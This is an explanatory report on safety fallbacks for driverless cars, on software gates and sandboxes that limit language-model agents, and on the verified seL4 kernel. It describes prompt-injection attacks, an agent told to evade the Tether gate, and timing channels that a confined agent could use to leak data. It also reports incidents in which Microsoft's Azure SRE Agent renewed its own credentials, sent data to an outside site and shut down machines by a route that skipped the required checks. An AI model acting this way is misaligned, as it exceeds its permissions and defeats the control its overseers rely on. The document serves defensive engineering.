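Here that is 800/40 − 10 = 10 minutes. If each car asked only once every four hours on a normal day, the same staff would be busy about 8% of the time, and nobody would see a problem in their workload. Waymo said its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

In the model, either halving the requests or doubling the staff would remove most of the waiting. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but the whole fleet now relies on the same outage information, and an error in it could affect many cars at once. Waymo also said it would revise its emergency plans and expand its training for first responders.

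As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park. It then brought them back to their depots in waves, to avoid adding to the traffic.

A safety case that considers one car at a time can miss this hazard. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck in traffic 0.1% of the time. If the causes are independent, ten or more will be stuck at once only about one nine-millionth of the time. But a single power cut can stop hundreds at once. The stopped cars may then block each other, as Stanford CIS observed in images from that Saturday. Clearing the jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars and their remote staff treat each vehicle as independent.

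### When to move and who decides

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the Waymo cars should have kept going. The same comparison explains both. Let p be the probability that moving will injure somebody, M the harm if it does, and S the harm from staying put. Moving is better only if

pM < S

If dragging a person is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, a car should pull over after a collision only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 0.1%. The Cruise car had just hit an unidentified object that its software presumed to be a person, so it could not justify assuming the chance was that low. At an unlit traffic light, the chance of causing harm by moving (p) is small for a car that crosses carefully, while the harm from stopping (S) grows with each additional car that stops, especially if fire engines need the road. A car cannot work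 out S from its immediate surroundings, because S depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

Asking a person helps if they can get information the car lacks, and get it in time. Remote staff then become part of the trusted base, and the safety case needs to show how many cars they can serve in a city-wide emergency, which is 400 in the example above. Designers also need to decide what a car does if no answer comes. After a collision it should normally stay put, but at a dark signal it could take its turn at the intersection or pull into the next legal parking space.

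Sometimes the whole fleet should stop because every car shares the same fault. All 950 Cruise units had the faulty collision software, so the October collision was evidence that any of them could fail in the same way. Cruise still kept driverless cars on the road for another three weeks, and its chief executive defended the decision by calling the event extremely rare. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet two days later. A planned withdrawal like this need not block the streets, because the cars can finish their trips and return to their depots a few at a time.

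### What the rules require of a fallback

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belong to separate treaties. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says they enter into force in late July 2026 and lists Britain, the United States, China and the EU among their supporters.

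The rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if a system relies on a user to take over and the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to such a condition. Other systems must operate without a user. According to a proposed guidance text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Manufacturers therefore have to justify their choice in the safety case that the rules require.

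The Global Technical Regulation does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and can give notice if it decides it cannot. In response, AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, asked for commonly recognised requirements for reaching a minimal risk condition and suggested considering a standard way to show whether a car is operating inside its approved domain.

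China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a user fails to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk maneuver" and be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report certain failures. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the draft's reporting rules, points out that manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not its reaching one in an unsafe place or its conflicts with other road users along the way. The Cruise car's pull-over would presumably have been reportable anyway because it injured someone, but a row of cars that stopped as designed and blocked an intersection might not be.

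## Software that checks what a language-model agent may do

A language-model agent can usually stop more safely than a moving car, so its engineers can often do without an elaborate backup. However, this makes them more dependent on the gate, the software that checks whether the agent may take an action.

The usual design for such a gate dates from 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that every request for a protected resource must pass. Programs must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to check thoroughly. Language models suit this design because they only produce text. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out, a model cannot affect the outside world directly. Ordinary software has to turn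 its text into tool calls, and a gate can inspect each call at that point. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business.)

An instruction in the model's prompt is no substitute for software checks. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a prompt that forbade leaking data and asked it to summarise a document containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials.

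### A proof that covers every possible model

*Containment Verification*, which Royce Moon and Lav Varshney published in May 2026, proves that a gate works without assuming anything about the AI behind it. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any value of a type called Action, which lists everything the surrounding software lets an agent request, such as reading a file or calling a tool. Because the proof must hold for every value at every step, it covers a careless model, a hostile one, and one far more capable than any that exists.

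The surrounding software, or containment layer, responds to each action by moving to a new state and emitting a boundary event, which represents the effect on the outside world. If the layer rejects the action, the event is "no effect". The safety policy is a condition on every step,

Π(s, a, e, s′)

where s is the state before the step, a the action, e the event and s′ the state afterwards. For example, the policy might require that if e is a file read, the file is in the agent's workspace. The agent may still ask for any file, since the condition restricts only what the layer does in response.

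Moon and Varshney describe the layer twice. The abstract model M contains just enough detail to state the policy, and the concrete model I describes how the software operates. One relation pairs states of M with states of I, and another pairs their events. I refines M if three conditions hold:

- **R1:** The starting states of M and I are paired.
- **R2:** From any paired states, whenever I can take a step with action a, M can take a step with the same action that produces a paired event and ends in a paired state.
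- **R3:** If M's step satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

By the soundness theorem, if M obeys its policy under every sequence of actions and I refines M, then I obeys its policy at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof is by matching steps. By R1, any run of I begins in a state paired with M's starting state. By R2, M can match each step of that run in turn, which gives a run of M with exactly the same actions. M is safe under every sequence of actions, including this one, so by R3, I is also safe at each step.

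The theorem's guarantee covers the outside world only if every effect the agent can have goes through the layer and appears as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and Wan and colleagues' bound depends on it too. The proof cannot establish this condition, so engineers also need to isolate the agent.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines, through an interface with four types of action. The policy allowed file reads only inside the workspace and calls only to approved tools, and it limited the number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked them. In four runs covering two agents, Dafny accepted every proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's workflow, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4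 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

A programmer could write PocketFlow's three restrictions in a few minutes. The proof adds assurance that no sequence of actions in the modelled software can bypass them, and it is quick enough to repeat when the framework changes. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on larger frameworks with dozens of action types.

### Rules that restrict nothing

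A language model that writes a specification after seeing the program may just describe what the program already does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the program from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also required each specification to be well-formed and its proof to fail both when the central content was removed and when a model inserted a plausible mistake.

A comparison test let the model see the program. One of the two agents looked up documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had fields for file reads and tool calls but none for documents. When the model could not see the program, it treated each document read as a tool call, so the rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list also restricted documents.

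When the model had access to the program, it left the field empty because documents were not tool calls. The rule was then true only because the field had no entries to check. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all three tests, but the rule did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

Moon and Varshney propose another test, which is whether each safety rule applies to something that can happen. This would catch a rule that never applies, but it would miss one that is mistaken. For example, they proved for PocketFlow that every recorded file path starts with the workspace's path. If this is a plain text comparison, "/workspace/../secrets" passes, even though the ".." leads out of the workspace. Other code would have to resolve the path first, and somebody would have to notice that the proof depends on that step.

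Permitting an agent to run general shell commands weakens the guarantee much more. A shell runs whatever commands it receives as text, including ones that delete files, start programs or contact other computers, but the layer can record only that the agent used the shell. The theorem is still true, but listing a folder and uploading its contents to a stranger now count as the same permitted action.

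One remedy is to give the agent a more limited way to run code. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which runs scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can reach files and services only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a policy. But coding agents are useful largely because they can run ordinary programs, so for them the gate has to determine what a command actually does.

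### Tracking where information has gone

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three shell commands. An agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and uploads the report again. The two uploads use exactly the same command, but a gate should allow only the first.

A gate that checks each command separately has to treat both uploads alike. As in Wan and colleagues' result about identical readings, it can reduce its risk of approving harmful actions only by blocking more safe ones. To tell the uploads apart, the gate needs a record of earlier commands rather than a better sensor.

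Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, remembers by attaching labels to data. The confidentiality labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Let L(f) be the label of file f, and T the label of everything the agent has read so far. Leaving out some details, such as labels for folders, the rules are:

- When the agent reads f, T becomes max(T, L(f)).
- When the agent writes to f, L(f) becomes max(L(f), T).
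- When a program copies f to g, L(g) becomes L(f).
- The agent may upload f to an unapproved address only if max(T, L(f)) is Public.

The inventory is Sensitive and the report starts as Public, so Tether allows the first upload. The copy makes the report Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. Passing the inventory through ten temporary files would not help the agent, because the label follows each copy. The agent has not seen the contents, so T does not change during the copying and the agent can still upload other public files.

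Under these rules, T never falls, so an agent that reads one Sensitive file cannot upload anything to an unapproved address for the rest of the session, even if the file is harmless. Sistla and colleagues say that rules for lowering labels would be easy to add, but somebody would have to justify each one as an exception.

Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a temporary layer over the file system and recording its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). A proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it. Tether makes the file changes permanent if the policy permits everything the command did, and otherwise discards them. The online version of Simplex also tests a command before approving it, but it has to simulate the machine, whereas Tether can run the real command.

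If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having passed from the first to the second, because system calls do not show which data a program used. This is a sound overapproximation of the kind Ammann describes, and it has the same drawback. A command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats their contents as read and may later block harmless actions.

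### What Tether proves and what it tests

The policy language and its rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule cannot cancel a refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they also proved seven properties that hold for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local machines. A language model wrote the proofs of these seven properties, which can be trusted because Lean checks them.

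All of this assumes that Tether correctly translates system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload", which nobody has proved. A program can copy a file in many ways, and if Tether missed one, the label would not follow the data. Sistla and colleagues therefore generated random sequences of file operations, using a randomly chosen method for each, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also told an AI agent to get past the gate. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names.

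They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each command. They tested it both with its usual rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Gate | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
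| Auto Mode, usual rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where they do not appear on the command line. Tether detects them because it monitors what the scripts do.

The perfect score covers only the 344 attacks that Tether can model, which exclude attacks that use databases or background processes. Tether can block these channels entirely, but that would also stop legitimate work. Even if the 344 were a random sample of future attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so a new user would probably see a rate higher than 4.7%.

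Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stopped. Fifty of the 74 false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, and a user might well want to know about those edits. Tracing the system calls also slowed the experiments noticeably, and Sistla and colleagues recommend faster tracing methods.

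### Following the causes of a tool call

Palumbo and colleagues track history at a higher level, through messages and tool calls. A later revision of their February 2026 paper calls the system FORGE, and the results below come from that version. FORGE builds a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, with edges connecting each node to the earlier ones it may depend on. Before a tool call takes effect, FORGE collects everything that could have influenced it, including messages from other agents.

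The policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language whose queries always finish. One rule is

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted input, directly or through a chain of other events. The rule therefore blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file could have influenced it, but allows it if only one could have. With this rule, the agent that had leaked the merger plans in all five trials leaked them in none, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. The average time per task rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

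If FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the relevant events correctly, it guarantees that a denied action never runs. This follows from the system's design, but Palumbo and colleagues did not give a machine-checked proof, whereas Sistla and colleagues did. The policy may also be wrong. If a language model translates it from English, the translation may not be faithful, so someone has to check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a source.

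In a customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised average success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on both. The gain was largest in tasks where FORGE had blocked an action. In the airline tasks where this happened, success rose by 31 percentage points. The policies encoded the companies' own rules, so a refusal often stopped a mistake that would have made the agent fail the task, and the agent could try again. The typical check took less than a millisecond, and average running time rose by less than 7%.

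The results were worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Palumbo and colleagues tested several defences, running 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times with each. In all the results below, the software also reminded the agent of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
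| A language model picks the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, blocking by information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checking each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. This rule is simple and strict, but an assistant that reads email encounters untrusted text constantly, so it could complete only a third of its tasks. The policy in the last row checks whether the user requested the specific action and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. It prevents nearly as many attacks and lets the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, but it still blocks about a quarter of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. For an agent that can only do minor damage, the low-overhead tool filter may be the better choice.

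### At the tool call or in the operating system

A gate at the tool call has the details needed to interpret an action. For example, it can identify a $400 refund to a particular customer and compare the amount with a limit. At the operating-system level, the same refund appears as an encrypted message to a web server. Sistla and colleagues' prototype can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests.

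A gate at the tool call does not monitor what happens inside a program that the agent runs. FORGE intercepts the agent framework's tool calls and common web libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues state that it does not protect against a program that opens a network connection by other means. A gate in the operating system can observe the connection whichever program makes it. Tether records system calls and blocks access to the few channels that bypass this record, such as memory shared between programs.

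Where the gate sits also affects how well it resists tampering. An agent that can run code on the gate's machine may be able to read, change or stop the gate. A tool gateway on another machine avoids this, as does a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's code. But most sandboxes rely on the operating system's kernel, its core program, and Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that for nearly a decade had let programs gain full control. Both types of gate therefore have a large trusted base unless the kernel beneath them has its own proof.

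An agent that handles refunds and also runs scripts needs both a tool gate and a sandbox. The gate can enforce the refund limit on calls that pass through it, and the sandbox can stop scripts from reaching the payment system by any other route.

### Permission rules at NVIDIA and Amazon

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in its own sandbox. According to NVIDIA (2026), each sandbox has its own policy file that sets file, network and process permissions, and the Linux kernel enforces the rules on file access. Giving one agent a permission does not change the permissions of the others.

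Agents often need new permissions during a task, and a person who approves many small changes may not notice what they add up to. OpenShell's developers have tested a way to check such changes with Z3, a program that solves logical formulas. For a proposed policy and a maximum that the owner has set, Z3 searches for a request x such that

proposed(x) = allow and maximum(x) = deny

If the solver finds a request x that the proposal allows but the maximum does not, the proposal is too permissive, and x is a counterexample. If it proves that no such x exists, the proposal stays within the maximum for every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. A further query checks whether a change is narrow enough. The check refuses any change that involves a feature the solver's model does not cover. Sistla and colleagues point out that these proofs are about single actions, so they would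 not detect the confidential inventory leaking through the report.

Amazon made Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It runs in a gateway between agents and their tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. Its rules are written in Cedar, a language without loops or memory, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. The gateway also hides tools that the policy would never let the agent use.

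AWS gives the example of a bulk discount for top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's tool call. The gate checks that the quantity is at least 50, but it cannot verify that the customer ordered that many without comparing the call with the order itself.

Administrators can write rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. Automated analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other, and compares old and new versions. In one of AWS's examples, the old rule excludes limited-edition products from the discount, and the new one excludes them only when the order exceeds 200 items. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked, so the analysis reports it as more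 permissive, even though the added condition looks stricter.

This analysis would catch some empty rules, such as the one in the PocketFlow experiment, but not a refund limit of $5,000 when the administrator meant $500. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar tool for its own policy language and warns that an AI-written policy may pass the existing tests and still fail in production. With such a tool, the administrator can state a separate requirement and have the solver prove that the policy meets it, but must still think of the requirement.

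In August 2026, Amazon added rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions, written in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. InfoQ (2026) lists rules that companies want, such as getting approval before acting, staying under a running total, and not contacting outsiders after handling confidential data. Dogwood can also limit how often an agent acts and require certain steps beforehand, according to AWS's announcement, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. Sistla and colleagues object that Dogwood works from a log of events and keeps no labels on files, so it can follow data only through a fixed number of copies. This limitation seems serious for an agent with shell access, though minor for one that handles refunds.

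### Four failures of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), two of the agent's engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe four incidents during its development, none of which involved an attacker.

In one case, the agent's temporary access to GitHub expired. It read the source code of the software that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure, persuaded a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for itself. In another case, it needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the test image to a free website that extracts text. It also found a customer's password and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.

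In the fourth incident, the agent made a wrong decision. It was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent drew on a similar case in its memory, in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead by a route that the approval rules did not cover.

Microsoft responded by running the agent's code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separate from the software that enforces the rules. Programs in the virtual machine never receive real credentials, only a placeholder that works for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real credential as the request leaves, so an agent would gain nothing by stealing the placeholder. The agent's permissions also depend on who is using it, so that a junior employee cannot get an administrator's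 access through a shared agent.

Microsoft still requires a person to approve every change its agent makes to live systems. The agent can read data on its own, and deletions are blocked. The engineers want to let low-risk changes through automatically, using an independent guard that scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it, but they call this the least settled part of the design. In the fourth incident, a history-based rule requiring five successful checks on the machine before a shutdown would have prevented the shutdown without any such scoring, provided the rule was enforced on every way of shutting the machine down.

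Covering every route has proved difficult. The engineers recently found that the agent could carry out a blocked action through another channel that skipped the checks, and that an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved it. Both are failures of effect exclusivity, and a proof about the gate would not have revealed them. Customers may also run the software without the protections a company describes. The article describes a network boundary that blocks outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default network mode and recommends that mode only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data.

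### Harms of content

A gate can allow or block an action based on its type, arguments and history. These checks cover many of the worst things an agent might do, such as copying its own weights to another computer, transferring money, deleting a database or switching off its monitoring. Moon and Varshney call these boundary failures, because the agent has to cross a boundary that software can guard. They exclude deception and manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. For example, a false report can have the same action type, recipient and length as a true one.

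When Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attempts that FORGE had fully blocked, only 0.2% to 0.3% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. These were in the agent's final reply to the user, which the gate did not check. The gap is larger for coding agents. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other cannot be judged without examining content. An agent allowed to edit a program can add a security hole, and Tether would treat this like any other edit.

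Some harmful content can be caught at a later boundary. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, FORGE prevented a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scanners had checked every recent edit. FORGE could do this without understanding the code, because it only had to confirm that the scans covered the edits and ran after them. The protection is only as good as the scanners, which look for known types of flaw and may miss a vulnerability that a capable agent has designed to look harmless.

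Deception also weakens gates that depend on human approval. If the Azure agent asks permission to restart a server, the approver may rely on the agent's account of the fault. A convincing false account could get a forbidden action approved, and the gate, working as designed, would allow it. The approver is therefore part of the trusted base and needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as logs taken directly from the server.

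## An operating-system kernel with a proof, tested in a helicopter

Gates and sandboxes depend on the operating system's kernel, which runs in the processor's most privileged mode and can change anything in memory. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has proved it free of faults that could undo the safeguards above it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a much smaller kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and proved that the C code does what its specification describes. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

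### Address spaces and capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves as much work as possible to ordinary programs. It separates programs' memory, shares out processor time, passes messages and checks permissions. Nearly all device drivers run outside it.

Each program has its own address space, a map from the addresses it uses to physical memory. A program cannot read or change memory that is missing from its map, because it has no address for that memory.

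The kernel records each permission as a capability, which identifies one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because only the kernel can write them. If an agent's only capability for communication is a channel to the gate, it cannot reach the network card or the gate's memory. Moon and Varshney's proof about agent frameworks had to assume this kind of isolation, and a kernel like seL4 can supply much of it.

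seL4 enforces whatever permissions the designer sets, even unsafe ones. If the designer gives the agent write access to the gate's memory, the kernel will allow the agent to write to it.

### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one above. For example, they describe scheduling, the choice of which program runs next, in increasing detail.

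| Description | Size | How it treats scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Run any program that is ready, or leave the processor idle |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | Search the queues from highest to lowest priority and run the first program that is ready |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, written for speed |

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. As in Moon and Varshney's theorem, refinement means that every step of the more detailed version has a matching step in the simpler one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. If someone proves for the abstract specification that Q is true after a system call whenever P is true before it, the same holds for the C code.

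The proof applies no matter how user programs change the memory they can access, so it covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the team has since proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. Further proofs show that the kernel prevents programs from changing data (integrity) or learning it (confidentiality) without permission.

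The 2009 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high grade of security certification, which would have cost $87 million for this kernel and provided less assurance. Students' use of the kernel and an early port had already exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144, mostly slips such as typos and misread specifications.

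Changes also take a lot of work to verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that much of the proof depended on. By 2024 the proofs covered several types of processor and were more than a million lines long, according to Lewis (2024).

### The HACMS attack tests

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) put seL4 into aircraft and invited a red team of professionals to attack them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. At the start, the red team took over the unmodified quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator.

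Researchers then rebuilt the software. By the programme's second phase, the quadcopter had a flight-control computer to keep it stable and a mission computer to communicate with the ground station and direct the route. seL4 ran on the mission computer and divided it into two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. The other ran Linux and a camera application, to represent the unverified software that most real aircraft carry. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly.

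DARPA gave the red team six weeks and all the source code, and let it run any software as administrator inside the Linux partition. The team destroyed the camera application during a quadcopter flight but could not break out of the partition, disturb the flying, or break in by radio. In the helicopter's flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

An AI agent that has taken over its sandbox is in much the same position as that red team. The aircraft could fly without the camera application, but an agent is useful only if other components act on its output. A partition cannot stop the agent from sending them a bad command through a permitted channel.

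In its third phase, HACMS dealt with part of this problem by adding a geofence, which overrides any behaviour that would take the aircraft out of a set area. The researchers proved the helicopter's geofence software correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware from a rogue maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already on it could take the helicopter out of its zone. The helicopter's system is close to a complete small example of the infrastructure that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, with a verified kernel separating an untrusted component from a simple safeguard.

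Six weeks without a break-in is weak evidence by itself. Another team might have succeeded, and this one did not have today's AI tools for finding software flaws. The proof is stronger because it covers attacks that nobody tried. But the test could not make up for the proof's main gap, since Fisher and colleagues assumed correct hardware and ruled out physical access.

### What the proof assumes

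The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. In that time, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. These defects involved the boot code and assumptions about the compiler and hardware. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a similar record. Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware.

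The seL4 proof starts after about 1,200 lines of boot code have set up the machine. It assumes that this code does so correctly, and that short assembly routines correctly manage the processor's caches and address translation.

Another assumption concerns devices that read and write memory without going through the processor, which engineers call direct memory access (DMA). An agent that controlled the driver for such a device might be able to make the device overwrite the kernel. Hardware can confine each device to certain addresses, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes this feature into account. This is a serious gap for AI because the accelerators that run large models move data by DMA.

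The proof also assumes that memory keeps the last value written to it. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges packed closely together, and repeated access to one row of cells can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit flips. A program could in principle use this to change data for which it has no capability, without making a forbidden request. The proof cannot exclude this because the program's instructions are all legitimate and the chip no longer behaves as the proof assumes. The proof also cannot establish which kernel a machine has loaded, which requires attestation, or stop someone from opening the case, which requires a tamper-resistant enclosure.

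Programs can also leak information more subtly, through timing. A program's memory use leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. A second program can time its own memory accesses and infer from the slow ones which parts of the cache the first program used. Two programs with no permitted channel between them could exchange messages this way, so a confined agent might use it to leak a secret. Operating systems can defend against this with measures known as time protection. In June, Sison (2026) was still doing preparatory work for a proof of time protection in seL4, described in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

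seL4's proofs also cover only one processor core. When several cores run kernel code at once, their steps can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and developers have found defects in seL4's unverified multicore version. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, is working on a simpler arrangement in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

Proofcraft has made faster progress on proofs for a single core. In August 2026 it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. In June it completed the RISC-V correctness proof for a version of seL4 meant for machines that run critical and less critical programs together under real-time deadlines. A Simplex design needs this kind of support because the backup controller must get its processor time however busy the main controller is.

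### Trusting the checker and reading the specification

A machine-checked proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. A program called a proof checker tests every step. It rejects an invalid step regardless of its source, so the steps can come from a person, a language model or a random-number generator. Sha's sorting example works the same way, with a simple check on the output of an untrusted program.

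The checker is therefore part of the trusted base and should ideally be small. Isabelle, the prover used to verify seL4, can export its proofs to a separate checker that is simple enough to inspect.

AI has made errors in proof checkers a more pressing concern. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its checker, and cites two post-mortems from August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Another is a Rust version. A bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to appear in the other's, so running both protects against a common-cause failure. The assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official checker checked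 the proof about Claude's checker, but a false proof would have to get past all the checkers.

Proof checking cannot establish whether a theorem is the one that people need. The 2009 abstract specification allows the kernel to leave the processor idle at any time. A kernel that always did so would satisfy that part of the specification, but a backup controller running on it would never act. The priority rule appears only in the executable specification, so an engineer who relies on the backup running first has to read that specification too.

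Klein and colleagues acknowledge a cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that, when both are written in the same notation, the specification is about a third of the size of the code and much simpler to reason about. People can read the specification's 4,900 lines with care, without having to read the 200,000 lines of proof.

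Careful reading matters more when an AI has written the theorem as well as the proof, because the file might, for instance, define a term in an unusual way or assume the result as an axiom. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code is informative only after some tests. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and as of November nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

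### Software proofs written by AI

Language models quickly got much better at this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 with a three-step human proof to illustrate why models struggled with software proofs.

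By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT had used AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching. They describe the work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, including some programs that run on the kernel |
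| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Subject of the proof | C code | Compiled machine code |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Boot code and DMA | Assumed correct | Covered |
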